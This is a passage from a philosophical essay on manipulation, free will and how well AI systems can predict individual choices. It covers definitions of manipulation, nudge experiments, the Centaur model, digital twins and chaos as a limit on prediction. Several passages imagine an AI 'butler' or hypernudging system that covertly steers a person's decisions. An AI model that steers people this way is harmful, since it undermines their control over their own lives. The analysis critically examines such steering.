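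De Marco and Cyr raise a problem about luck for Deery and Nahmias's account. A beginner neurosurgeon tries to turn Nelida, a sweet-natured woman, into a killer. By pure luck he succeeds, and she kills her neighbour. When he tries the operation on others, most of them die. Since almost any small change would have ruined the first operation, his plan is only loosely tied to the murder, so the account implies that Nelida is its source. De Marco and Cyr find this hard to believe. In another of their cases, an electromagnetic storm replaces Natalie's values overnight with a killer's, and she kills her neighbour. She seems no more responsible than Nelida, although nobody steered her.

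These are serious objections to the idea that only being under someone's control can take away responsibility, but they are less serious for what the account implies about the butler. Nelida and Natalie have both lost the values they had lived by, which is terrible whether or not anyone planned it. The woman who took the hospital job has kept her values. If she has become less free, it is because the butler controls what she does with them, and a butler that chose the right greeting by luck would have had very little control.

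In a later paper, *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias argue that perfect prediction may be impossible even in a deterministic world with laws like ours. If they are right, Diana could not exist in such a world, and the zygote argument does not show that determinism threatens free will there. They also argue that a manipulator who can't predict perfectly can't form the kind of intention the argument requires. De Marco and Cyr reply that this is too demanding, because people often carry out long-term plans and control one another without perfect foresight. A card sharp doesn't need to know what every player will do to make sure he wins. So a butler would not need Diana's powers to control much of what happens to someone, though the more often its plans failed, the more that person would remain the source of their own choices.

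### What people say when asked

In "It's OK if 'My Brain Made Me Do It'" (2014), Eddy Nahmias, Jason Shepard and Shane Reuter tested whether people see perfect prediction by itself as a threat to free will. Participants read about future brain-scanning technology that let scientists predict all of a person's decisions from her earlier brain activity. Most still said that she acted of her own free will and was responsible, except when the technology could also be used to change her behaviour. The results were similar in a second experiment, which stressed that decisions are physical events in the brain, and in a third, which replaced the scanner with mind readers.

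This supports Armstrong's view that knowing what Petrov will choose does not make his choice less free. It tells us less about the porridge example, because a machine that can change people's decisions as well as predict them is more like Plum's button than like the breakfast example.

Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw studied the steerer's intention in "Manipulating Morality" (2015). In their five studies, someone does something wrong in a difficult situation that a third party has created. Participants blamed the wrongdoer less if the third party had intended the wrong act. The effect appeared only when the act precisely matched what the third party intended, and it seemed to arise because participants saw the third party as controlling the wrongdoer. Later studies in the series gave evidence that participants were not simply shifting some of the blame to the third party, or imagining that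 the situation left the wrongdoer less choice. Of these experiments, this series is the closest to the case of the cook, because it varies the purpose behind the situation. But De Marco and Cyr note that the difference in blame was small.

Murray and Lombrozo (2017) confirmed that people hold a manipulated person less responsible, then ran six more experiments to find out which features of the manipulation cause this. People judged the person least responsible when the manipulation bypassed his own mental states. This suggests that people care more about what a manipulator does to someone's thinking than about his having a plan. De Marco and Cyr doubt that the comparisons isolate the planner's role. In one story, someone drugs a businessman so that he desperately wants to kill, and he does. In another, a nut falls into his coffee and he flips the table over, killing the person in front of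 him, because he would rather kill someone than be scalded. The first story has a planner, but the drug also changes the man far more than the nut does.

Even a perfect experiment would show only how people use words such as "free" and "responsible". That is useful evidence, because philosophers often claim that everyone shares their reaction to a case. But people can be wrong about what they are reacting to. For example, they may blame Petrov less because they are so angry with the cook. Mele guards against this by letting us suppose that Diana is insane and can't be blamed for anything. The storm case also avoids the problem, because no one does the steering.

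Kadri Vihvelin raises a further difficulty for the zygote argument, which De Marco and Cyr describe in their survey. Suppose people think that Ernie isn't free because he is Diana's tool. The argument fails whether or not that is a good reason. If it is, Ernie differs from an ordinary person in a deterministic world, who is nobody's tool. If it isn't, people's judgment is no evidence that he isn't free. But Vihvelin's dilemma leaves open whether the reason is good, which we need to know in Petrov's case.

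### The steered person's freedom and the steerer's guilt

The question is difficult partly because people may be judging something other than freedom. De Marco and Cyr report that Fischer, in a 2017 paper, suggests we are noticing that the victim has lost autonomy, and he thinks responsibility does not require autonomy. This fits the distinction between free will and self-determination. Petrov could be fully responsible for keeping quiet, because he understood the situation and could have responded to better evidence. He could still have had less control over the course of his life than he would have had without the cook.

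People may also be judging the cook. Patrick Todd asks us to imagine that God designs a universe in which Ernie will murder someone, and then blames Ernie for it. Todd finds it hard to believe that Ernie is blameworthy, and even harder to believe that God is entitled to blame him. He takes this as evidence that determinism rules out responsibility, but others reply that God lost the right to blame Ernie by being involved in the murder. That reply is more convincing in the case of the cook, who could hardly reproach Petrov for failing to report the missiles, although Petrov's commanders could.

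Petrov and the cook could both be fully responsible, Petrov for what he decided and the cook for trying to decide it for him. The cook's guilt depends on what he intended, what he knew and whether he had a good enough reason, not on whether the porridge worked. We therefore can't judge how free Petrov was by how badly the cook behaved.

A case with control but no purpose would help separate the two. Suppose that Petrov has an odd metabolism that nobody designed. If he eats or sleeps differently, it compensates so that he is always just cautious enough to keep quiet. Nobody is steering him, but he is as certain to keep quiet as he would be with the determined butler. If he seems just as unfree, then his freedom depends on whether something holds him to one outcome, and a purpose is only the most likely reason for that to happen. If he seems free, then being subject to someone else's will is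 what matters. Experimenters could ask people about this case alongside the two butlers and the shortage of eggs, preferably with a decision that isn't a crime, so that participants don't confuse freedom with blame.

Their answers would not settle what people ought to care about. Petrov thought about the alarm in the same way on all three mornings, and that thinking is relevant to whether he should be held responsible for his silence. It is also relevant to how far he was running his own life, but so is what the butler would have done if Petrov had been about to pick up the telephone.

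## Which small influences count as manipulation

A butler is steering Petrov if it serves him porridge because of what he will then decide, but not all steering is manipulation. Manipulation can be described as a suspect influence that is neither force nor honest persuasion, but that mostly rules things out, and philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. People can object to gaslighting without a definition, but the butler's methods are so mild that whether they count as manipulation may depend on the definition used.

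### Bypassing reason

On one account, manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason. The usual example is a subliminal advert. If a message too brief to read could make people buy a drink, it would do so without playing any part in their reasoning.

Taken literally, the account leaves out most everyday manipulation. A woman whose mother makes her feel guilty about moving away still thinks about whether to move, and takes the guilt into account. A looser version would count any influence that isn't rational, but this includes too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people who dress up for a job interview. Their clothes that day are hardly evidence of what they are like on other days, yet it would be odd to accuse them of manipulation. Graphic pictures of the effects of smoking raise the same problem when smokers already know about those effects. Fear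 of a real danger may be rational, but then we need to know which appeals to emotion are rational, and that is close to the original question.

### Causing a mistake

Robert Noggle tried to define manipulation in *Manipulative Actions* (1996). He thinks beliefs, desires and emotions have standards. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what is relevant. In his view, manipulating someone means trying to make her fall short of these standards. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unjustified jealousy. A smoker's fear of disease, by contrast, suits his situation.

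Whether an influence counts as manipulation can depend on whose standards we apply. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, discusses a case from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. He keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. He sincerely believes she ought to feel guilty. Noggle's 1996 account uses the manipulator's own standards, so it implies that the father has not manipulated her. Other philosophers use objective standards, which would avoid this result if her guilt is excessive. The choice of standards matters even more for machines, because a machine with no view about what anyone ought to feel could never manipulate on the 1996 account.

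Pressure is a harder problem. A teenager who nags their parents for a new phone may not cause any false belief or misplaced emotion. In a 2025 book, Noggle replies that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgment, which is also a mistake. That is true of some parents who give in. Others may sensibly decide that a peaceful evening is worth the price of a phone, and it is hard to say what mistake they have made.

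The woman who took the hospital job after a warm greeting may not have made a mistake either. She believed nothing false, and the job suited her as well as the bank would have. She could still have been manipulated on Massimo Renzo's account. He thinks manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those people do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. If her good mood tipped the decision, she may have taken a suitable job for a poor reason. But if the greeting reminded her how much she enjoys looking after people, her reason was a good one.

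### Hiding the influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. An influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported that, according to internal documents, Facebook could detect when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used this to target adverts. An advert timed for such a moment would fit the definition well, since the teenager would see the advert without knowing why it had appeared then.

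Klenk objects that manipulation is often done openly. Janice may know what her father is doing. In another of Klenk's cases, Zaire works in online marketing and has no plans for children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows why and tries to ignore them, but they still make her doubt her plans. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts to hide the influence, and say that people can take an influence into account once they know about it. But Janice's father need not have tried to hide anything, and Zaire doubted her plans even though she knew why she was seeing the adverts.

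Klenk's other objection is weaker. On this definition, a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride has not manipulated the buyer if the buyer sees through it. Klenk thinks that what the salesman did should not depend on what the buyer noticed. But we can say that the salesman tried to manipulate the buyer and failed, just as a burglar who finds the safe empty has tried to steal.

The butler's influence is hidden, because the woman notices the warmth but not its purpose. It is less clear that the butler has exploited a weakness, since most people would call responding to warmth part of being sociable. A system that could predict her response to almost anything could use her virtues as easily as her weaknesses.

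### Not caring whether the person sees a reason

Klenk argues that manipulation is careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if he tries to get another person to do, think or feel something without caring whether his method shows her a reason to. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives the example of YouTube's recommendation system, which selects videos for how well they hold viewers' attention, whether or not they give viewers a reason to watch.

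Klenk now calls this carelessness "indifference", but Armstrong uses the word to mean almost the reverse. Armstrong's indifferent butler gives no weight to what Petrov will decide, while Klenk's manipulator cares very much what people decide but doesn't care whether they see why they should decide that way.

This account applies easily to machines because it doesn't require anyone to have intended the result. If manipulation requires intention, it is unclear whether software can manipulate. Some philosophers say it does so only in a looser sense, and others would attribute the manipulation to careless designers. The butler is an easier case than most because it picks the greeting for its effect, whatever we call the process inside it.

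The weakness of Klenk's account is its breadth. It counts a host as a manipulator if he smiles to put a nervous guest at ease, because he doesn't choose the smile to show the guest a reason to relax. Klenk accepts that parents who use whatever works on small children are manipulating them, and suspects that this is often permissible, because on his account "manipulation" implies no blame. This is consistent, but it means we can't infer that the butler has done anything suspect from the fact that it manipulates.

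The account also implies that honest arguments can be manipulative. Klenk borrows Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they will win her the election, and who would presumably use another method if it worked better. Similarly, a system that asks the woman about her commute first because it predicts where that question will lead is manipulating her, even if the question is fair.

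### Sunstein's matter of degree

Sunstein proposed in 2016 that an action is manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. A surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation might say that 90 percent of patients survive it rather than that 10 percent die. Some evidence suggests that more patients agree when they hear the first figure, although both mean the same thing. The surgeon gives accurate information but relies on something other than the patient's reflection on it.

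A stranger who shouts "Look out!" at a pedestrian doesn't appeal to reflection either, and nobody would call that manipulation. The word "sufficiently" in the definition excludes this case, because a pedestrian in front of a bus has no time to reflect. But then we must know how much reflection a situation calls for before we can apply the definition. In his 2025 book on manipulation, Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture the ordinary concept. He proposes a legal right against some forms of manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose. That may work for companies that make it needlessly difficult to cancel a subscription, but it helps less with an influence as small as a greeting, which regulators are unlikely to ban.

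### Four ways to fill a hospital post

Suppose two jobs would suit the woman equally well, and a system knows how to get her to choose the one at the hospital. It could fill in "hospital" on her application form in advance, list the hospital first, greet her warmly or serve porridge. It picks one of these because it knows the effect, and it doesn't tell her. The table applies each definition to these acts, using the literal version of the first definition.

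| Act | Bypassing reason | Causing a mistake | Hidden influence | Carelessness | Sunstein (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A default on the form | Only if she leaves it there without thinking | Only if she mistakes it for advice | Yes | Yes | Slightly, since she can see both options |
| The hospital listed first | In part, if the order directs her attention unnoticed | Only if the hospital gets more attention than it deserves | Yes | Yes | Slightly, since she can see both options |
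| A warmer greeting | No, if she still thinks the decision through | Only if her mood makes the hospital seem better than it is | Yes, if responding to warmth is a weakness | Yes | Yes, if choosing a career calls for an appeal to reflection |
| Porridge for breakfast | In part, since it works through her body | Only if it makes her judgment worse | Yes, if responding to food is a weakness | Yes | Yes, if choosing a career calls for an appeal to reflection |

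Noggle and Klenk could disagree about all four. Suppose the porridge makes her calmer, so that she compares the jobs more carefully than she would have after eggs. Noggle's account depends on what happens in her mind, so the butler has not manipulated her, because it has improved her thinking. On Klenk's account, the butler has manipulated her because of how it picked the breakfast: it would have served whatever worked. Someone who objects to the butler even when the woman thinks clearly and chooses well needs an account closer to Klenk's.

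Some philosophers would exclude the first two acts because they change the woman's situation without acting on her mind. Joel Rudinow describes a case that counts against this view. A man who wants to be admitted to a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is suicidal, and the officer brings him in. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him. The man has changed only her situation, yet he seems to have manipulated her as well as the officer. Changing a situation can also be a way of acting on someone's mind, as when Iago influences Othello by leaving a handkerchief where it will be found.

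### Whether nudges respect people's judgment

In "To Nudge or Not to Nudge" (2010), Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch distinguish rational persuasion from what they call shaping, which uses flaws in people's decision-making to get them to choose a particular option. They argue that shaping reduces people's control over their own deliberation and can threaten liberty, in a broad sense, as much as open coercion does. In "Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges," Hausman later observes that nudges for people's own good are meant to correct flawed deliberation through the same mental mechanisms that made it flawed.

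In "Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink" (2019), Neil Levy denies that nudges generally work this way and argues that many of them give people reasons. An employee whose employer enrolls her in a pension may take this as a sign that the employer recommends it. If the employer knows more about pensions than she does, she is responding to evidence, even if she never puts it into words. In "Nudges for people who think" (2025), Szollosi, Wang-Ly and Newell also reject the common picture of people as "cognitive misers" who avoid mental effort. They argue that a nudge's success depends partly on how closely people's understanding of the choice matches the designer's.

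Levy's reply works best when the implied advice is sincere. If the system filled in "hospital" only because it knew the woman would leave it there, she would be treating its prediction about her as a recommendation. His reply also covers some nudges better than others. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (2022) notes that the order of candidates on a ballot has a small but well-documented effect on votes. Voters who know that the order is alphabetical have no reason to treat it as advice. A greeting may be evidence that the butler likes the woman, but neither the greeting nor the porridge is evidence about hospitals.

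Susser and colleagues judge each nudge separately. They don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, because labels help people reflect. They think placing healthy food at eye level plausibly is manipulative, because it works outside people's awareness and relies on a bias, though they say the good that some manipulation does may justify it. Klenk is less selective and says that planners manipulate people when they choose a nudge merely because it works, even if they care about those people.

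Defenders of nudges also say that no presentation is neutral. The surgeon has to describe the risk somehow, and if she gives both figures, one must come first. They are right that she can't avoid all influence, but as the case of the crowded subway car showed, unavoidable contact doesn't excuse a deliberate push. Whichever figure she puts first will influence patients, but she is trying to decide for them only if she chooses it because it is more likely to get their consent, rather than because it is easier to understand.

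### Nudges that keep adjusting

Karen Yeung argues in "'Hypernudge'" (2017) that systems that use large amounts of data have changed what nudging is. A cafeteria that puts salad in front of the lasagne does so for every customer every day, whereas a hypernudge adapts to each person and keeps changing. A person's responses affect what she sees next, her data go back to the designers for further use, and what the system learns about other people changes how it treats her.

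On Klenk's account, both the salad and the personalized version are manipulative if their designer cares only about results, so they don't differ in kind. The difference is clearer on Deery and Nahmias's theory of control. The default in the savings plan changed only some employees' choices. A system using hypernudges could try different nudges on the others and keep adjusting them until they worked. Each attempt might be as mild as a default, but together they would leave far fewer people free to reach a different result.

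Personalization also weakens Levy's defence. A default that every employee gets could well be advice, but a default that a system picks for one woman because she is especially likely to accept it gives her no information about which pension is best.

### When people know about the default

If manipulation must be hidden, disclosing a nudge should stop it from being manipulative, but the nudge can still work. In "Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged" (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues found that defaults still influenced people who were told about them. Participants filled in hypothetical instructions about medical care near the end of life, on forms with a default already selected. Some learned about the defaults beforehand, while others learned afterwards and could change their answers.

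In "Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?" (2018), Hendrik Bruns and colleagues tested how a default affected real contributions to reducing carbon emissions. They told some participants that the default might influence them, others what it was for, and others both. The default raised contributions, and they found no significant change in its effect from any of these disclosures.

These results are awkward for the view that manipulation must be hidden. On that view, a disclosed default isn't manipulative, yet it may influence people about as much as a secret one. Someone who objected to the secret default because it took over people's decisions has little reason to accept the disclosed one. Susser and colleagues could reply that knowing a default can influence people is different from noticing that it is influencing you. A participant might read the warning and assume it applied to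 other people.

The experiments also fit Levy's view, since people who take a default as advice have no reason to abandon it when they learn that someone chose it on purpose. They fit the view that people don't bother to change defaults, too. The disclosures in both experiments were also less pointed than the butler's would have to be. The butler might well provoke the woman into choosing the bank by telling her, "I greeted you warmly because I predicted that you would then take the hospital job."

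### Testing for something nobody can define

Researchers who test AI systems for manipulation still have to choose a definition. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define it as influencing decisions by deliberately getting around or weakening a person's capacity to reason. They cite Noggle, Susser and Klenk in support, although these philosophers' accounts differ on whether the porridge counts as manipulation. They also treat nudging as separate, which would exclude the default and the order of the list. One of their measures is how often a model uses manipulative cues in conversation. A friendly greeting would probably not count as one, however precisely a system had calculated its effect.

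Their distinction between harm in the process and harm in the outcome helps explain the contented woman's case, because the butler could have wronged her by how it influenced her even if she is happy in her job. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists "influence and manipulation" among the risks from malicious use and puts risks to human autonomy in a separate section, under systemic risks. A butler that steers someone for her own good does not fit well under malicious use.

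Philosophers do not agree either. The Journal of Practical Ethics scheduled a debate between Noggle and Shlomo Cohen for September 2026, with replies from four other authors to follow in March 2027. Cohen denies that manipulation has a strict definition. He thinks we call an influence manipulative when it seems apt to describe it as operating someone like a machine. How apt that seems depends on several features that come in degrees, such as how far the influence departs from what people expect. People expect a warm greeting at breakfast, but choosing one by comparing the decisions that different greetings are predicted to produce is much more like operating a machine. Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad, since much of it merely makes social life easier.

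Even on the more common view that manipulation is usually wrong, it can be justified. Suppose Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. He may well have done the right thing, though an honest way of helping her would have been better. He arguably also supported her autonomy overall, since she had already decided to leave. *Autonomy and online manipulation* goes further and argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. If so, the butler's greeting could meet some definition of manipulation without reducing the woman's control over her life. Showing that she has less control would take evidence of how the greetings affect her.

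## How well individual choices can be predicted

To steer a woman towards a hospital job by how he greets her, a butler has to know what she would choose after a warm greeting and after a curt one. If she would choose the hospital either way, the greeting makes no difference. Most prediction studies instead test forecasts of how a group will behave on average, or of what one person will do if nothing changes.

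The butler needs to know whether she would choose the hospital or the bank after a warm greeting, and which she would choose after a curt one. Nobody can observe both choices on the same morning, so an experiment that greets many people warmly or curtly at random can only estimate the average difference. Suppose 60 percent choose the hospital after a warm greeting and 50 percent after a curt one. The warm greeting may have switched 10 percent of people from the bank to the hospital and changed nobody else's choice. But it could also have switched 50 percent to the hospital and 40 percent to the bank, and in that case a butler that relied on the average would often push people the wrong way.

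Predicting what someone will do isn't enough to steer them either. A woman who has wanted to work in a hospital since she was six is easy to predict, but a greeting is unlikely to change her mind. Small influences matter in close decisions. If someone leans slightly towards the bank, a warm greeting changes their choice only if its pull is stronger than their leaning, so the butler has to know that leaning to within roughly the size of the pull. A smaller influence can tip fewer people, and the butler has to know them more exactly.

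### Groups and laboratory games

AI systems can already predict the behaviour of groups fairly well. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that needs no interviews or records of individuals. On opinion surveys of a kind it had trained on, it got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 76.8 percent for a statistical model based on demographics. This could help a government plan a campaign, but it wouldn't show how to approach a particular person.

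Centaur comes closer to predicting individuals. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues describe how they built it by further training Llama, Meta's language model, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. In a typical task, a participant repeatedly picks one of two slot machines and sees how many points she has won or lost. The researchers kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data and had Centaur predict each choice these people made from the same person's earlier choices in the experiment.

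The researchers scored predictions by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what people actually did. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and models that psychologists had built for the particular tasks scored 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 percent, compared with 56 percent for Llama and 57 percent for the specialized models. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment. It also beat them when a story about spaceships was changed to one about magic carpets, which Centaur had not seen in training.

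Critics have mostly attacked the claim that Centaur is a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, since it proposes no mechanisms and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also examines the step from reproducing people's choices to sharing the mechanisms behind them. This objection matters less here, because a butler could steer people without being able to explain them. But a model that has learned only regularities may fail in situations unlike its training data, such as when someone is influenced in a new way.

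Centaur also knows very little about the people it predicts. Binz and colleagues say that their data mostly neglect individual differences such as age and personality, which they hope to add. They suggest using Centaur to find out which experimental designs would have the largest effects. That is closer to what a steerer needs, though it still concerns averages. (Other researchers have used a network trained on people's choices to steer players of simple games.)

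### Copies of particular people

An older test found that individual life outcomes were hard to predict. In "Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration" (2020), Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported on the Fragile Families Challenge, which gave 160 teams data on more than 4,000 American families. The data included nearly 13,000 variables covering a child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. For families whose outcomes the teams had not seen, the best entries explained about 20 percent of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5 percent in the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well.

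However, an eviction depends on landlords and employers as well as the family's own decisions. It should be easier to predict what someone will say about politics next week, and researchers have tried to do this with simulated copies of people, often called digital twins. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys and played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. The latest version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, to answer as each person would, without seeing that person's answers to the questions being tested.

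| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly | Average error in the games (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.39 |
| The same guess for everyone | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

On the survey, predictions from demographics were hardly better than guessing the most common answer to each question. Adding the interview and the person's other survey answers closed about two thirds of the gap between that guess and how consistently people repeated their own answers. Predictions could be even more accurate than people are consistent, because a butler that knew how someone had slept might predict that she would answer differently today.

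In the games, none of the simulations based on participants' own accounts of themselves predicted their choices better than assuming that everyone would play the average. Park and colleagues think interviews may reveal people's values without revealing how they act on them when money is at stake. When the researchers randomly removed 80 percent of each interview transcript, accuracy on the survey with the interview alone fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. More information of the same kind may therefore do little to improve predictions of what someone will do.

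*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test, using twins based on each person's answers to more than 500 questions. It compared the twins with those people in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' average accuracy was 0.748. A model given only people's demographics scored 0.746, and one given no information about them scored 0.734. The twins were somewhat better at predicting how people differed from one another. Their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with those of the people they represented, compared with 0.15 using demographics alone, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation between people.

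The results differ partly because Park and colleagues used a newer model and asked many questions about settled attitudes, which people may well reveal in a long interview about their lives. Their better simulations were also more specific to the individual. Those based on interviews and surveys matched the person 73 percent of the time and matched a generic simulation, which had no information about the person, 64 percent of the time. Those based only on demographics were more like the generic simulation than like the person.

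### From predicting answers to predicting responses

Park and colleagues also repeated five published experiments with both the participants and their simulations. The best-informed simulations were good at ranking the experiments by effect size, but they exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. One experiment had almost no effect on people. Simulations based on demographics showed a significant effect, and those based on surveys showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The simulations that used the interviews showed no significant effect, which was correct. A butler that relied on the demographic or survey simulations would have wrongly concluded that it had found a way to influence people.

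These are all average effects, and a twin can predict an average effect correctly even if it is wrong about every individual. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) sets out a model by Patryk Perkowski that shows how. Person i's response is

Y_i(Z) = θ_i + Zτ + ε_i(Z)

where Z is 1 if she gets the treatment and 0 if she does not, θ_i is what is stable about her, τ is the effect of the treatment, and ε_i(Z) is noise. If the twin overestimates her response by the same amount with and without the treatment, that error disappears when we subtract one response from the other. But the model gives everyone the same τ. It can justify using twins to estimate how well a warm greeting works in general, but it assumes away the differences between people that a butler would need to know about.

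*Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) is closer to what the butler needs, because its twins predicted how the same person would rate different messages meant to change behaviour. Their predictions were more accurate than those of standard machine learning and of language models without personal histories. The paper warns that these ratings may not capture how a message affects behaviour, since someone may rate a warning as very effective and still ignore it.

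### Errors that grow

Today's twins may fail because the models are poor or because they have too little information about people, and a superintelligent system could have better models and more information. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that some of the difficulty would remain no matter how intelligent the AI was. In a chaotic system, small differences in starting conditions grow exponentially. Weather forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days the simulations are less accurate than the historical average for the place.

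If an initial error grows at rate λ, it is e^(λt) times as large after time t. A forecast remains useful until the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, so

horizon = (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error).

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so even large improvements in precision add relatively little to it. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds ln(1000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), a companion page, reports that uncertainty about the brain's electrical activity doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds during an epileptic seizure. At that rate, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only three to five seconds.

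But a seizure is an unusual state, and researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal brain activity show chaos at all. Even if individual neurons are chaotic, the decisions they produce may be stable. In rabbits, the part of the brain that processes smell normally fires chaotically but settles into a regular pattern when the rabbit smells an odour it has learned. AI Impacts calls the strong claim that human behaviour is unpredictable in general "clearly false", since people can predict some of it long in advance.

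Many decisions are stable in this way. Someone with a severe nut allergy will refuse a peanut biscuit no matter how she slept or who offers it. A small influence wouldn't change her decision, so predicting it doesn't help the butler steer her. Other decisions could be so sensitive that a greeting would change them, but so would a slammed door or a stray memory an hour later. The butler can steer only decisions that are sensitive to its greeting but not to too many things it can't foresee.

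Petrov's cook had a very hard task by this standard. He served breakfast in the morning and the alarm came that night, so he had to foresee both how the day's events would affect Petrov and that the satellites would falsely detect missiles.

### Correcting instead of foreseeing

A system that can intervene more than once doesn't need to predict nearly as far ahead. Suppose errors in predicting the woman's mood double every hour, and she will choose a job ten hours after breakfast. If the butler only greets her at breakfast, its initial error will have grown about a thousandfold by the time she chooses. If it sees her every hour and adjusts what it says, the error only doubles between meetings. One reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* compared this to pinball. An expert player can't predict where the ball will be in a minute, but he can keep it in parts of the table where he can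 still control it.

AI Impacts accepts that someone could be controllable without being predictable, but only if the corrections come faster than the errors grow and are of the same kind as whatever causes the errors. If random motion of atoms inside the brain caused them, the controller would have to intervene at that scale, which a remark over lunch could not do. The second condition seems too strict for the butler. It only needs to influence which job she takes, so if it sees her starting to favour the bank, it can respond to that without undoing the atomic event behind it.

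Chaos therefore protects someone better against a single nudge at breakfast than against a system that is always with her. If the system had to keep intervening, a retreat in the countryside might end its influence on her mood, but it would not undo her acceptance of a job. Another reader thought the retreat would be enough to clear her mind of the system's influence. Constant correction also made the determined butler worse on Deery and Nahmias's account.

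### Whether people are unpredictable in principle

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) considers a deeper limit on prediction, which he calls Knightian unpredictability. The name comes from the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainty with no known odds. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists know the odds exactly. With Knightian unpredictability, even the odds would be unknowable.

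Aaronson suggests that human choices could be unpredictable because of "freebits", tiny quantum states whose uncertainty goes back to the beginning of the universe. Science News' *Finding a quantum way to make free will possible* explains that a freebit might slightly change a signal in a brain cell, and chaotic activity in the brain could then amplify the change until it affected a decision. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* points out that quantum mechanics forbids a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, so even a detailed brain scan would fail to predict decisions if they depended on such states.

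Nobody knows whether any decision depends on freebits. Aaronson treats this as a scientific question, and a machine that could reliably predict people from brain scans would count strongly against his idea. The experiments with Centaur show that a model can estimate the odds of many choices, at least in simple games. A butler can work with odds, because it succeeds whenever its greetings make the woman more likely to choose the hospital. Freebits would protect her only if they also made the effect of the greeting unpredictable.

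Being unpredictable is also different from running one's own life. Another commenter proposed that people could resist steering by basing decisions on randomness that the system can't influence. If the woman chose between the jobs by tossing a coin, no greeting could change the result, but she wouldn't be choosing for her own reasons either.

### Predictions that people hear about

So far the butler has kept its prediction to itself. Announcing it could make it false, just as a person could defy Nesov's proof of what she would do. With groups, this problem often has a solution. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that an election forecast can account for its own effect, provided that voters' reactions change smoothly with the figure announced. Suppose that when a forecaster announces that p percent will vote for a candidate, 30 + p/2 percent do. A forecast of 60 percent will then come true.

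There can also be more than one prediction that would come true if announced. If the woman would take whichever job the butler says she will, at the hospital or the bank, the butler can make either prediction come true. The accuracy of its prediction would then be no evidence that the butler had merely foreseen her choice.

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, studied what happens when people believe an AI has predicted their choice but do not know what it predicted. They used a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants saw two boxes and could take both or only the second. The first always held one dollar. The second held three dollars if an AI had predicted that they would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always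 paid one dollar more than taking only the second.

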